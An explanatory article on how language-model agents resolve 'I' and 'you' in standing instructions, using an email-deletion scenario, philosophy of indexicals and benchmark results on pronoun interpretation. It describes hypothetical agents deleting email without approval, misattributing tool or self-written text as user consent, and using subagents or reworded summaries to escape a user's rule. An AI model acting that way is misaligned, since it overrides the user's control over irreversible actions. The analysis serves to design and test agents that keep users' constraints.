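# What "I" and "you" refer to in standing instructions given to language model agents

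## What is a standing instruction, and who can be speaking in an agent's session?

Ana asks an AI agent to help her clear an inbox of several thousand emails. Before they begin, she types, "Do not delete any email until I tell you to." The agent agrees, and they spend the next few hours working through newsletters, invoices and old threads. Ana expects the rule to hold all that time without her repeating it. Her rule is a standing instruction, one that should govern every later action it applies to until someone withdraws it.

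Whether the agent follows Ana's rule depends on things she mostly does not see. Her sentence is one line in a long text, much of it written by others, and the agent's model receives that text again each time it has to produce the next action.

### How the harness builds the model's input

A large language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces another sequence. It cannot open a mailbox on its own. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as an application that repeatedly calls a language model and carries out the actions the model requests. The software that calls the model and carries out those actions is the harness. In the glossary for its coding agent, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

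The harness offers the model tools, which in Ana's case list, read and delete emails. To use one, the model writes a structured request with the tool's name and arguments. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of the choices that builders of such software face, treats the model's reply as a request, not a decision. The model can write a call to the delete tool, but that call deletes an email only if the harness runs it.

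Ana's session runs in two nested loops. When she sends a message, the harness adds it to the session record and sends the record to the model, along with descriptions of the tools and a fixed block of instructions called the system prompt. The model might respond with a request to list the fifty oldest emails. The harness runs the request, appends the list to the record and sends everything to the model again. This inner loop repeats, sometimes dozens of times, until the model replies without a tool call. The harness then shows Ana that reply and waits for her next message, which starts the outer loop again.

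Between rounds the model retains nothing of the session except what the harness sends back to it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) shows this for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Each new request repeats the previous one in full and adds the latest reasoning, tool calls and results at the end. So when the model decides at four in the afternoon whether a newsletter should go, it processes Ana's rule from the morning afresh, near the top of a text that has grown by hundreds of entries, most of which Ana neither wrote nor saw.

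The text can't grow indefinitely, because every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one request. As a session nears that limit, the harness performs compaction, which replaces the older part of the record with a shorter version, usually a summary written by a model. The harness may keep the full transcript in storage, but later requests contain only the shorter version, because summarizing the whole history again for every request would cost too much. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that, for a session of 800,000 tokens with the model Claude Fable 5, one summary of 100,000 tokens costs $13 and takes about 26 minutes. After compaction, Ana's rule reaches the model only if the shorter version contains it, and it may no longer be in her words.

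### Whose words are in the stream

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, describe everything the model processes as one continuous stream of tokens, including instructions, questions, web pages and the model's own reasoning. Role tags divide the stream, labeling each stretch of text by its source and indicating how the model should treat it. By Ye and colleagues' account, a user tag marks text from outside that may be hostile and needs a response. An assistant tag marks the model's own earlier output, and a separate tag marks its reasoning, which it should trust and act on. A tool tag marks material that the model should use but never obey.

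The tags also rank the messages. Bolin lists the order in Codex, from highest to lowest, as system, developer, user, and assistant. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages*, a guide for developers, explains that the model treats a user message as coming from the end user and a system message as coming from the operator, the business or developer that runs the application. When the two conflict, the operator's instruction takes priority.

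Ana would probably count two speakers in her session, herself and the agent. There can easily be eight sources of text.

| Source | Example from Ana's session | Role under which a harness may send it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | "You are an email assistant for the staff of this company." | system or developer |
| User | "Do not delete any email until I tell you to." | user, sometimes system |
| The model's replies | "I found 212 newsletters. Shall I list them?" | assistant |
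| The model's reasoning | "Ana seems to want the newsletters gone." | a reasoning tag of its own |
| Tools | The text of an email from Ana's bank | tool or user |
| Automatic notices | "The inbox has changed since the last listing." | user, developer or system |
| Other agents | A report from a second agent that checked the invoices | tool or user |
| Summaries | "The user is clearing out promotional mail." | varies between harnesses |

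The user tag matters most for Ana's rule, and it covers much more than what she types. Before a person's first message in Codex, the harness inserts a message with the user role that gives the working directory and the type of command line. It may insert another that gathers standing instructions from several files. Claude Code similarly loads a file called CLAUDE.md as a user message at the start of every session. The person at the keyboard may have written that file months ago, or a colleague or employer may have written it. An organisation can supply its own CLAUDE.md, and the harness joins all the files it finds into one text.

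Claude Code also adds notices automatically as a session runs, which Anthropic calls system reminders. One might report that a file has changed on disk, and another might list the skills available to the agent. With some models, they are sent as separate system messages. With others, they are placed inside a user message, in a wrapper that identifies them as reminders.

Tool output can also reach the model in a user message. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* instructs developers to return a tool's result in a new message with the role of user, so if Ana's agent opens an email from her bank, the bank's words go to the model in a user message. Anthropic notes that some other companies' interfaces have a special role for tools. The words of a subagent, an agent that another agent starts and instructs, may also arrive in a user message. In Claude Code, starting a subagent is a tool call, and the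 subagent's report comes back as the result.

The model may still be able to tell the bank from Ana. The tool result inside the user message has its own type, and the reminder has its wrapper. The role in the harness's request is also not quite the same as the tag in the model's input. Bolin points out that the provider's server turns the list of messages into the final prompt, and the server may mark the parts more finely than the harness did. But the outer label "user" does not show whether Ana wrote a given sentence.

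A user's words can also appear under the operator's tag. Suppose Ana types "fine, delete those" while the agent is still busy with an earlier request. Anthropic's guide recommends that the application relay such input as a system message after the next tool result, so that the model takes it into account as it continues working. In the guide's example, the relayed text opens with "The user sent the following message while you were working", followed by what the user typed. Ana's consent would then appear under the operator's tag, inside a sentence that the harness composed. Her consent may also arrive without any speaker's tag. When Joshi probed a harness of his own, he found that a decision the person makes by clicking an option enters the record as a tool result, not as typed text.

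The harness can track who typed what. In Joshi's design, each message from the person is marked as theirs, and the harness never counts text from other agents as consent when it checks whether an action may run. This protects the harness's own decisions, but the model may not draw the same distinctions when it processes the stream.

### Rules in the text and checks in the software

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies rules very close to Ana's, including "don't act until I tell you to", and calls them side constraints. A side constraint is a rule whose removal leaves the task the same but changes which ways of doing it are acceptable. It stays in force until someone revises or revokes it, or until its scope ends. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to email Sarah that the user will be late, and adds "show me the draft before sending anything from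 now on". After the agent sends that email, the rule still applies to the next one, whoever it is for.

Wang and colleagues sort such rules by what they bind: the actions a system takes, the information it gives out, the process it uses to reach an answer, its choice among equally good answers, or the form of its text. Ana's rule binds an action. Wang and colleagues also confine the term to instructions from users, which is narrower than necessary for standing instructions in general, because an operator can issue one too. For instance, an operator might add a rule mid-session about how the agent must write database queries from then on.

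An approval requirement is a standing instruction that forbids an action until a stated party has agreed to it. Ana's rule has the parts that any approval requirement needs: an act (deleting email), a party who must hold back ("you"), a party who can lift the ban ("I") and an event that lifts it (telling). The rule doesn't specify how much one approval covers. If Ana agrees to the deletion of twelve newsletters, she has in a sense told the agent to delete email, and a very literal reader could conclude that the ban is over. She presumably means only those twelve, but the reader has to infer that.

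It also leaves enforcement to the reader. Ana typed her rule into the conversation, so it exists only as text in the stream, and if the model writes a call to the delete tool, her sentence doesn't stop the harness from running it. In Claude Code, by contrast, a person can write permission rules that allow a tool, deny it, or make the harness ask first. The harness checks each call against the deny rules, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first match. Anthropic states that Claude Code enforces these rules, not the model, and that instructions in a prompt or in CLAUDE.md shape what the model tries to do but don't change what the harness permits.

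If Ana had set an ask rule on the delete tool, the harness would halt a deletion requested by the model and show her a permission prompt describing the action. The call would run only if she accepted. In Claude Code, such a prompt can offer a plain yes, a yes that also covers later commands of the same pattern, a switch to another permission mode, and a no. Ana would have to choose how far her consent extends, which her typed rule never required. The check would work even if nothing of that rule remained in the model's context, because it compares the call's name and arguments with a list and has no pronouns to interpret.

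Software checks also have gaps. A rule that matches the text of a command can miss the same program when the agent invokes it in another form, and Anthropic warns developers not to treat such a rule as a security boundary. An ask rule on Ana's delete tool would not apply to a script that empties the mailbox another way. Course slides from UT Austin separate what the agent can touch from when it must ask, and assign the first to limits that the operating system imposes. Permission requests also don't always go to a person. Recent versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal sessions in a mode where a second model reviews most actions in the user's place, although an explicit ask rule still brings up a prompt.

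People will still type rules like Ana's, because doing so takes five seconds and needs no settings file, and because plain language can express conditions that no list of tool names can, such as "nothing from my sister unless I have already answered it". But the rule's effect depends entirely on how the model interprets it.

### What "I" and "you" have to do with it

Ana's rule refers to her and the agent only as "I" and "you". These are indexicals, words whose referent depends on who is speaking to whom. The model has to work out the referents again at every step, in a stream where the operator, the tools, other agents and the model itself may all have used the same words. The rule protects Ana's inbox only as long as the model takes "I" to mean Ana and "you" to mean the agent, and the message that lifts the ban really comes from her.

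Suppose that late in the day the agent deletes two hundred emails without Ana's approval. The model may now take "I" or "you" in her rule to refer to a different party than it did in the morning, a change called reference drift. Or the rule may have dropped out of the record at compaction, leaving no "I" to misread. Or the model may have taken a "go ahead" from a tool result, or from its own earlier output, as Ana's. In this last error, called misattribution, "I" still refers to Ana, but the model is wrong about who spoke. The inbox looks the same in all three cases, but they need very different fixes. Clearer pronouns, for example, will not restore a rule missing from the summary. When an approval requirement fails, one therefore has to ask whether the reference of "I" and "you" changed during the session or something else went wrong.

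## What fixes the reference of "I" and "you", and who is "I" in an instruction read later?

To tell whether "I" has changed its reference since the morning, we need to know what fixed it in the morning. The standard answer comes from the philosopher David Kaplan's *Demonstratives* (1977). Kaplan called his theory "uncontrovertable and largely uncontroversial", and most of it is obvious when applied to Ana's rule. The theory is harder to apply to a sentence that one person writes and another reads much later, and many of the rules people give to agents are sentences like this.

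### One rule of the language, many referents

On Kaplan's account, an indexical has two kinds of meaning, character and content. Its character is a rule that every competent speaker knows. For "I", the rule is that the word refers to whoever is speaking or writing. An indexical's content is what it contributes to a statement on a particular occasion. If Ana says "I was insulted yesterday" on Monday and Ben says it on Tuesday, "I" and "yesterday" keep the same character but differ in content. Ana has said that she was insulted on Sunday, and Ben has said that he was insulted on Monday.

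"I" automatically refers to the speaker, even if he points at somebody else while saying it or sincerely believes that he is somebody else. "You" is a little less automatic. It normally refers to the addressee, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals*, who the addressee is plausibly depends in part on whom the speaker intends to address. In 1977 Kaplan's contexts contained only a speaker, a time, a place and a possible world. He added the addressee in a later essay, *Afterthoughts*.

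In this account, a character is a function that takes a context and returns a content. A content is a function that takes a circumstance, roughly a state of the world at a time, and returns an extension. The extension of a referring word is the person or thing it refers to, and the extension of a sentence is its truth value.

Ana types her rule at 9:05. Leaving the possible world aside, the context of utterance is

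c = (speaker: Ana, addressee: the agent, time: 9:05, place: this session)

The character of "I" applied to c returns Ana, and the character of "you" returns the agent. The agent is also the unspoken subject of "do not delete". The content of the whole sentence is therefore that the agent deletes no email until Ana tells the agent to. Kaplan wrote about statements, which are true or false, and Ana has given a command, but this content can still serve as the condition for obeying it.

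Whether the agent has obeyed then depends on the facts. At noon it has deleted nothing, so it has obeyed. At two it deletes twelve newsletters just after Ana writes "delete those twelve", and it has still obeyed. If it deletes two hundred emails at four and Ana has written nothing further, it has broken the rule.

The context was used only once in this calculation, to supply Ana and the agent. Everything after that depended on the circumstances, which change throughout the day. Kaplan thought that earlier theorists, including himself, had made the mistake of treating context and circumstances as the same thing. His test sentence was "I am here now". Nobody can utter it falsely, but it was not a necessary truth that Kaplan was in Portland giving a paper, since he could have been at home working in his garden.

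A model that confused the two would misread Ana's rule. When it processes the rule at four o'clock, it is about to produce text in which "I" will refer to the agent. If it applied the character of "I" to this new context, the rule would forbid deletion only until the agent gave permission, which the agent could do at any time. On Kaplan's account this is a mistake, because reading a sentence doesn't make the reader its speaker. The context that determines who "I" refers to is still the one from 9:05. However, the only trace of that context in the token stream may be a role tag containing the word "user".

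Even a model with a perfect grasp of the character of "I" could get its reference wrong. Kaplan remarks in a footnote that someone can hear "I" twice without knowing whether the content was the same, only that it was the same if the same person was speaking. A model that attributes a line from the bank's email to Ana may interpret the word "I" correctly but have the wrong speaker.

People often have to change their words to express the same content in a new context. Kaplan takes this point from the logician Gottlob Frege, who observed that someone who wants to repeat what he said yesterday using the word "today" must now say "yesterday". Likewise, if Ben described Ana's rule to a friend, he would say that the agent must not delete any email until she tells it to, replacing the pronouns to keep the content. If he instead typed Ana's exact words to the agent, he would make a new rule that he,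 not Ana, could lift. A model writing a compaction summary is also reporting Ana's rule, so it changes the rule if it copies her words but drops her name.

### Why "the agent must wait" is not yet "I must wait"

Removing the pronouns, as in "The agent must not delete any email until Ana approves," doesn't quite solve these problems. Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, shows why with a story about following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail got thicker with each lap. Eventually Perry realized that the torn sack was in his own cart.

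Perry had believed all along, correctly, that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. Although that belief was about him, it didn't make him stop. He stopped when he came to believe something he would put as "I am making a mess". Replacing the description with his name doesn't help, because "John Perry is making a mess" explains why he stopped only if we add that he believed he was John Perry. As Perry points out, "de Gaulle is making a mess" would explain it just as well if we added that he believed he was de Gaulle.

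A model can likewise register that the agent must wait for Ana and still delete her email, if it does not take itself to be that agent. This is mainly a danger when two agents share a session. Perry imagines two lost campers who trust the same guidebook and agree with every sentence in it, but disagree about where they are. Similarly, two agents could load the same instruction file, accept every line, and disagree about which of them has to wait.

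Some philosophers doubt that action depends on first-person thought to this extent. They argue that a company can act without having any thought of the form "I". Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, still maintains that there are essential indexicals in the sense he meant in 1979. Language model agents give each side an example. An ask rule in the harness stops a delete call without any first-person thought. But a rule that exists only as text takes effect through the model's reading of it, so the model has to work out which of the parties mentioned in the text it is.

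### Quotation, reports, and languages in which "I" shifts

Kaplan also made a stronger claim, that no phrase in English can make "I" refer to anyone but the actual speaker. He called phrases that would do this monsters. His example was "In some contexts it is true that I am not tired now." English speakers take this sentence to be about the person who utters it. If "In some contexts it is true that" were a monster, the sentence would be true as long as somebody was not tired at some time.

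He allowed one exception, quotation marks, because a speaker who quotes a word mentions it without using it. "Otto said 'I am a fool'" means that Otto called himself a fool, whereas "Otto said that I am a fool" means that Otto called the person now speaking a fool.

When an agent's model writes a summary at compaction, the choice between direct and indirect quotation can decide who controls Ana's inbox. If the summary says 'Ana said "I will decide"', Ana decides. If it says "Ana said that I will decide", English grammar gives the decision to the summary's author, which is the agent. "Ana said that she will decide" correctly gives it back to Ana. "Ana said I will decide", with no "that" and no punctuation, is the riskiest version because people write it with either meaning. Similarly, "you" refers to the agent that wrote the summary in 'Ana told me "you must wait"', but to whoever reads the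 summary in "Ana told me that you must wait".

In some languages, "I" can refer to the person being reported even when the report has a word for "that". Every such report involves two contexts, one belonging to the person reporting and one to the person reported (Sundaresan 2019). In an English report with "that", "I" refers to the person reporting. The linguist Roberts compares "John says that I am a hero" with its word-for-word Amharic counterpart, which can mean that John called himself a hero. Linguists call this indexical shift. Amharic permits it, and Slave, a language of northern Canada, requires it in some reports.

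In *A plea for monsters* (2002), Schlenker used such languages as evidence against Kaplan, arguing that reports of speech and thought always manipulate the context, even in English, where the pronoun "I" happens not to show it. Shift occurs on five continents and in at least ten language families, according to LINGUIST List's notice of *A Theory of Indexical Shift*, a 2020 book in which the linguist Amy Rose Deal draws on Nez Perce, Zazaki, Korean and Uyghur, among others. Sundaresan adds that languages shift more readily after verbs of saying than after other verbs of attitude. Other linguists reply that many of the apparently shifted pronouns are quoted, in which case the exception for quotation already covers them.

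The dispute has limited bearing on Ana's case. A reader who takes the English sentence "Ana said that I will decide" to leave the decision with Ana has misread the grammar, though he may have guessed correctly what she said, but the same reading of the equivalent Amharic sentence may be correct. A model that summarizes an Amharic conversation in English therefore has to convert the pronouns, and only experiments can show how well models do that.

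Kaplan also put an awkward English example in a footnote and left it open. The example, from the philosopher Richmond Thomason, is "Never put off until tomorrow what you can do today." If "today" refers to the day of speaking, the proverb is advice about a single day, yet everyone takes it as advice for every day. It is in effect a standing instruction, and its indexicals seem to take new referents each time somebody follows it. If "today" can do that, perhaps "I" and "you" can too.

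### Messages that wait for a reader

The best-known cases of this kind are answering machine messages. People used to record "I am not here now", and their callers learned something true from it. But if nobody can utter "I am here now" falsely, then nobody can truly say that sentence. Kaplan suggested, again in a footnote, that "now" in such a message refers to the time of playback.

*The Answering Machine Paradox* (Sidelle, 1991) proposes that someone who records a message on an answering machine is arranging to make an utterance later, when somebody calls. Sidelle compares this with planting a bomb on a plane. The bomber destroys the plane when the bomb explodes, even if he is thousands of miles away by then. The usual rules for indexicals still work if we apply them to the later utterance. "Now" refers to the time of the call and "here" to wherever the machine is, so someone who moves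 house needn't record a new message.

Predelli (1998), in *Utterance, Interpretation and the Logic of Indexicals*, distinguishes the context in which someone produces a message from the context in which the reader should interpret it, and holds that the writer's intention determines the second. Bianchi (2013), in *Illocutions in context*, adapts one of his examples. Mr Jones goes out at eight in the morning and leaves a note for his wife, whom he expects home from work at five: "I'm not here now. Meet me in two hours at Cipriani's." Suppose her train is late and she reads the note at six. On Predelli's account, he still means seven in the evening, because he intended the two hours to run from five, whereas counting from the moment of reading would make it eight.

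In the cases so far, "I" has referred to the person who wrote or recorded the words. Corazza, Fish and Gorvett challenged that view in 2002. Atkin (2006), in *There's No Place Like "Here" and No Time Like "Now"*, gives a case of the kind they had in mind. A lecturer sees students waiting outside a colleague's empty office. The day before, he wrote "I am not here now" on a Post-it for his own door, and he now sticks it on the colleague's door. The students correctly take "I" to refer to the colleague, even though the colleague didn't write the note.

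Corazza and his co-authors appeal to convention. Someone reading a note on an office door can tell who is away without knowing what the lecturer was thinking. According to Briciu's *Indexicals and Communicative Affordances*, their view has separate conventions for letters and for answering machines. Dodd and Sweeney's *Indexicals and utterance production* (2010) distinguishes the party who says something from the party who merely produces the words, which allows another reply. If the lecturer only produced the words, "I" may still refer to the speaker, but it is unclear who the speaker is, or whether there is one.

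Rule files raise this question. Suppose Ana's agent loads a CLAUDE.md file with the line "Ask me before you delete anything". Ana copied the file from Omar, who works in another department and wrote it months ago for his own projects. If one applies the character of "me" to the act of writing, the agent must ask Omar, which hardly anyone would want. If Ana's intention in copying the file counts, the agent must ask Ana. By convention, the agent should probably ask whoever is working with it where the file is now. That is also Ana, at least until she hands over to someone else.

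Philosophers have not settled on one account. Atkin objects that a theory that first finds the right context still has trouble with ordinary remarks such as "Here Mozart gives the line of the refrain to the oboe", whispered at a concert. The context is the concert hall at that moment, so "here" should refer to the hall, but the whisperer means a moment in the music. One possible reply is that this "here" is a demonstrative, like "this" said while pointing, and that whatever is conspicuous at the time helps fix its reference. But the door the Post-it hangs on can help in the same way, and then the search for a special context seems unnecessary. Ciecierski (2022), in *A Note on the Demonstrative Uses of Indexicals*, treats the odd uses of "now" and "I" as demonstrative, which leaves the classical theory intact. Stevens (2020) also defends the classical theory, by treating displaced messages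 much like quotations.

Michaelson holds in *Shifty Characters* that recording technologies bring special conventions for indexicals. But the medium alone doesn't determine what an indexical refers to, as two examples of writing on paper in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy show. On a postcard from Venice, "now" refers to the time of writing, while in a will that begins "if my lawyer is reading this, I am now dead", it refers to the time of reading. For wills, the law apparently stipulates that the time of death counts. Sidelle thinks this solves the practical problem but gets the meaning wrong, a compromise that people who write rules for agents might well accept.

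A newer proposal by the philosopher Radulescu, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, offers a useful way to sort agents' rules. A writer produces a word and sets a "detonation condition", such as the moment of writing, the moment of reading, or reading by one particular person. The word gets its referent when that condition is met. For Ana's typed rule, the condition is met as soon as she types it. If she types "leave today's invoices alone" on Monday and the session runs past midnight, she still means Monday's. If the same line is in a rule file, the condition is plausibly met each time the harness loads the file, so on Tuesday the line applies to Tuesday's invoices. "Me" in that file may also refer to a different person on Tuesday.

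"You" varies in the same way. On a billboard that says "Jesus loves you!", it seems to refer to whoever reads it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with a case in which Homer leaves his butler a note saying "I am leaving you in charge of my affairs", and his wife finds it first but is not put in charge by it. The case goes back to Bianchi's *How to do things with recorded words* (2013), which is about which context determines the force of a recorded utterance, such as whether it counts as an order. A subagent that comes across instructions to the main agent may be the one addressed, like the butler, or only a reader, like the wife, and the sentence alone doesn't determine which.

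### When "I" means whoever holds a position

*Indexicality and Deixis* (Nunberg, 1993) gives the example of a condemned prisoner who says, "I am traditionally allowed to order whatever I like for my last meal", though there is no tradition about this particular man. It also includes a president who says, "The Founders invested me with sole responsibility for appointing Supreme Court justices", and a chess teacher who tells a beginner that according to the textbooks "you often get in trouble with that move", though this is the beginner's first lesson.

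Nunberg explains these uses by dividing the interpretation of "I" into two steps. The hearer first identifies the speaker, whom Nunberg calls the index. The hearer then goes from the index to something that corresponds to it, usually the speaker but sometimes one of the speaker's properties, such as being president. Names don't allow the second step, so "The Founders invested George Bush with sole responsibility" is a false claim about Bush himself.

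Not everyone accepts that "I" itself has this second use. One objection is that the prisoner has loosely combined two thoughts: that tradition allows a condemned prisoner to choose his last meal, and that he is such a prisoner. King, in the abstract of a talk on *"Descriptive Readings" of Indexicals and Demonstratives*, holds that different mechanisms produce different examples. An agent has to handle such sentences whichever theory is right, because people use and understand them.

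Nunberg finds that this reading generally needs a word or phrase such as "traditionally" or "could have", which brings in situations other than the present one. When a detective says "You are insane" to a murderer, he means that man, not whoever committed the murder. Ana's rule, however, covers every later occasion on which the agent might delete something, so "until I tell you to" could mean until Ana does, or until the person in charge of the inbox does.

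When someone says "until I say so", the decision sometimes passes to whoever takes their place. A foreman who says "Nobody opens that valve until I say so" and then goes home has presumably left the decision to the night foreman. But a woman who tells her brother "Don't open my letters until I say so" has not left it to the next person who sits at her desk. The difference is that the foreman had a say because of his job, and the woman because the letters are hers. A person's say over a work inbox comes partly from the job and partly from the messages being their own.

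Ana may not have had either reading in mind. Nunberg discusses a mother who tells her child "We don't talk with our mouths full". The mother could not define the group she means by "we", and the child doesn't need a definition to understand her. If nobody had mentioned a handover when Ana typed her rule, there may be no fact about whether she spoke as herself, as the user or as the owner of the account. In that case, an agent can't find one by reading her sentence more carefully.

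### Ben takes over, and a subagent does the deleting

So far Ana has been all of these, so the readings have given the same result. Suppose instead that the inbox is shared and the account belongs to Carla, who runs the office. At five, Ana goes home and Ben continues in the same session. Meanwhile, the agent starts a subagent to work through the newsletters. Ana's rule is still in the record.

| "I" stands for | "You" is only this session's agent | "You" is any agent that inherits the task |
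|---|---|---|
| The author of the rule | Ana may approve. The rule does not address the subagent. | Ana may approve, and the subagent must wait for her too. |
| The current user | Ben may approve. The rule does not address the subagent. | Ben may approve, and the subagent must wait for him too. |
| The account owner | Carla may approve. The rule does not address the subagent. | Carla may approve, and the subagent must wait for her too. |

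Ben writes, "Fine, delete the rest of the newsletters", and the agent does. The reference of "I" may have drifted from Ana to Ben, or the model may have taken "I" to mean the current user from the start. In the second case, the content is, in Kaplan's terms, a function that returns Ana at nine and Ben at five, and the function stays the same while the circumstances change. Reference drift occurs only if the model first took "I" to be Ana in particular and later took it to be Ben. The agent deletes the newsletters in both cases, so distinguishing them requires knowing how the model read the rule in the morning.

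The author reading is the most literal and often the safest, because an agent that insists on hearing from Ana delays Ben, while one that wrongly accepts Ben's word may permanently delete email. But it is less safe than the others if Ana has left the company and writes from home to have everything deleted, because the agent would obey her only under the author reading. An agent that can't tell which reading applies would do best to ask, ideally before Ana goes home.

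Even on the narrow reading, "you" refers to the agent that persists through the session, across many model calls and any compaction. Ana cannot have been addressing only the model run that first processed her sentence, because that run ended seconds later and the rule would have ended with it.

The narrow reading also doesn't give the first agent a way around Ana's rule. The rule may not address the subagent, but it forbids the first agent to delete email, and starting a subagent to do the job is a way of deleting email. Similarly, Sidelle's bomber destroyed the plane, although he was far away when it happened. The first agent therefore breaks Ana's rule even though the subagent breaks no rule of its own.

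What "I" and "you" refer to also depends on how the first agent passes the rule on. If it copies "Do not delete any email until I tell you to" into the subagent's instructions without quotation marks or a name, the first agent becomes the speaker and the subagent becomes the addressee. By the ordinary rules of English, the first agent may then lift the ban, and Ana no longer has a say, even though her wording is unchanged. The current-user reading carries a similar risk, because the subagent may take the agent that started it to be its user.

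### Five ways for Ana's rule to fail

If two hundred emails have disappeared without Ana's approval, at least five things may have happened. It helps to imagine asking the agent, just before the deletion, who can lift the ban and whether that party has lifted it.

| Failure | What has happened | The agent's likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| The rule is lost | No faithful version of the rule remains in the model's input. | There is no ban. |
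| The rule is ignored | The rule is there and the model has the parties right, but it requests the deletion anyway. | Ana can, and she hasn't. |
| "I" or "you" goes to the wrong party | The rule is there, but the model takes one of the pronouns to be someone else. | Ben can, or I can, or the ban is on another agent. |
| A message goes to the wrong author | The model takes "I" to be Ana, but credits her with words that someone else wrote. | Ana can, and she has (citing a message that isn't hers). |
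| An approval is stretched | Ana approved one deletion, and the model applies her approval to others. | Ana can, and she has (citing her real message about twelve newsletters). |

Only the wrong-party failure is about reference, and not every case of it is drift. A model that misreads "I" at 9:05 a.m. and still misreads it the same way at 4 p.m. has not drifted. Evidence of drift therefore has to include how the model read "I" early in the session as well as late. The model's answers about who "I" refers to are imperfect evidence, because what it writes about a rule may not match what it does when it requests a tool call.

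A summary can keep the words of a rule but change who "I" refers to. In the line "The user said not to delete any email until I tell you to", "I" ordinarily refers to the author of the summary. The line seems to preserve the rule, and a search for the rule's key words would find it. A model that reads the line may follow the grammar correctly and still identify the wrong party, because the summarizing model made a mistake earlier.

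The two errors that are hardest to tell apart involve the agent's own words. Suppose the agent writes "Go ahead and delete the rest" in its reasoning, and the deletion follows. The model may have taken the "I" in the rule to mean the agent, and so treated the agent's own words as permission. Or it may have taken "I" to mean Ana, but attributed the line to her. Replacing "I" with Ana's name in the rule might prevent the first error, but it would not prevent the second, because in that case the model read "I" correctly and was wrong about who wrote the line.

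## How well do models interpret "I" and "you" in tests?

Short reading tests are a reasonable place to begin, because a model that misreads "I" in a four-line story is unlikely to read it correctly in a session that lasts all day. In *Un-considering Contextual Information*, Oğuz, Bakman and Yaldiz (2025) published what they believe is the first such test for English. Their English Indexical Dataset has 1,600 questions, 400 each for "I", "you", "here" and "tomorrow". They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, four leading models of 2024. The models were very good at "I" but much worse at "you".

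### Who will get good grades?

Each question starts with a short story told by a named narrator. The story ends with a sentence about what someone else said or thought, and the model then picks one of two answers. In one item, the narrator is Stephen, a graduate student in Los Angeles who has a friend called Adam. Final exams are a week away. The item comes in four versions.

| What Stephen says about Adam | Last sentence | Who will get good grades? |
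|---|---|---|
| He always encourages Stephen. | Adam thinks that I will get good grades. | Stephen |
| He outperforms everyone and brags about it. | Adam says that I will get good grades. | Stephen |
| He always encourages Stephen. | Adam says "I will get good grades". | Adam |
| He outperforms everyone and brags about it. | Adam says "I will get good grades". | Adam |

The story is meant to mislead the model. In the second version, it suggests that "I" is Adam, because someone who brags is likely to predict good grades for himself, but "I" without quotation marks can only be Stephen. In the third version, the encouraging friend suggests Stephen, but the quotation marks make "I" refer to Adam. The story would be a fair clue to who "he" is in "Adam says that he will get good grades", but the model has to ignore it when interpreting "I".

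Without quotation marks, the four models averaged 99% on "I". With them, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged more than 94% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 89%. DeepSeek-V3 scored at most 78% on quoted sentences, and only 17% when the story pointed to the narrator. Oğuz and colleagues suspect that it tends to pick the narrator in general, which would not lower its score on unquoted sentences because the narrator is always the right answer there.

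The 99% result is only partly good for Ana. A model that follows English grammar this closely will also follow it when a badly written summary says "Ana said that I will decide", and so will take "I" to mean the summary's writer instead of Ana. A model with DeepSeek-V3's weakness could misread even the correct summary, 'Ana said "I will decide"'.

In the items for "you", the narrator speaks to the model and gives it a name. Jerry calls the model Ryan and mentions his friends Dylan and Gregory. He then reports that Dylan, while speaking to Samuel, "said that Gregory saw you at the conference". Here "you" refers to Ryan if it is Jerry's own word, but to Samuel if Jerry puts Dylan's remark in quotation marks. Either Ryan or Samuel met Gregory at a conference, depending on the version of the story.

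All four models were less accurate on "you" than on "I". They scored lower when the story made the wrong person seem more plausible, and lower again when the remark was in quotation marks. Gemini 1.5 Pro got 92% without quotation marks but dropped to the level of the others with them. Oğuz and colleagues conclude that the models chose a referent for "you" mainly by what made sense in the story, when the form of the sentence should have decided it. The same pattern was extreme for "here", where accuracy on unquoted sentences was above 96% with one kind of story and below 2% with the other.

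The exact scores for "you" may be unreliable because the paper's sample items swap the correct answers, giving Samuel for the unquoted sentence and Ryan for the quoted one. This may be a misprint, but if the scoring used the same labels, it counted right answers as wrong. The samples for "tomorrow" have the same error, and the results look strange. The paper reports that when someone had announced last summer that an appointment was "tomorrow", Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro always placed the appointment in the future, even when the announcement was quoted directly. If the labels were reversed, the models actually gave the sensible answer, that the appointment was in the past. The finding that the story influences how models interpret "you" is more reliable than the scores, because mislabelled answers couldn't make a model answer differently when only the story changed.

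The test has other limits. GPT-4o wrote the stories and questions and was also one of the models tested. The researchers checked a random quarter of the items by hand. The hundred sentences for each word follow one basic pattern. The models had to answer without explanation, so they could not reason in writing. The paper calls the results for "I" almost human-like but reports no human scores. All four models are now old, and no published study appears to have repeated the test on newer ones.

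### An earlier test in Turkish

A year earlier, Oğuz, Ciftci and Bakman (2024), in *Do LLMs Recognize me, When I is not me*, had reported much poorer results for Turkish, one of the languages with indexical shift. Turkish allows the shift when the reported clause has an ordinary finite verb, so the Turkish for "Burak thinks I graduated" can mean that either Burak or the speaker graduated, and listeners decide from the context. If the clause has a noun-like verb form instead, the sentence can only mean that the speaker graduated. The test's 156 questions, all about the first person, combined both kinds of clause with stories that favoured one reading or the other.

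GPT-4 was right on 88% of the finite clauses, where shift is possible, and on 55% of the others. Its answers followed the story, and clause type had no significant effect on them. The same was true of GPT-3.5 and of Aya, a model trained on 101 languages. Following the story is the right policy only when Turkish grammar leaves the choice to context. The speaker was the correct answer to three quarters of the questions, so always answering "the speaker" would have scored 75%, slightly better than GPT-4's average of 72%.

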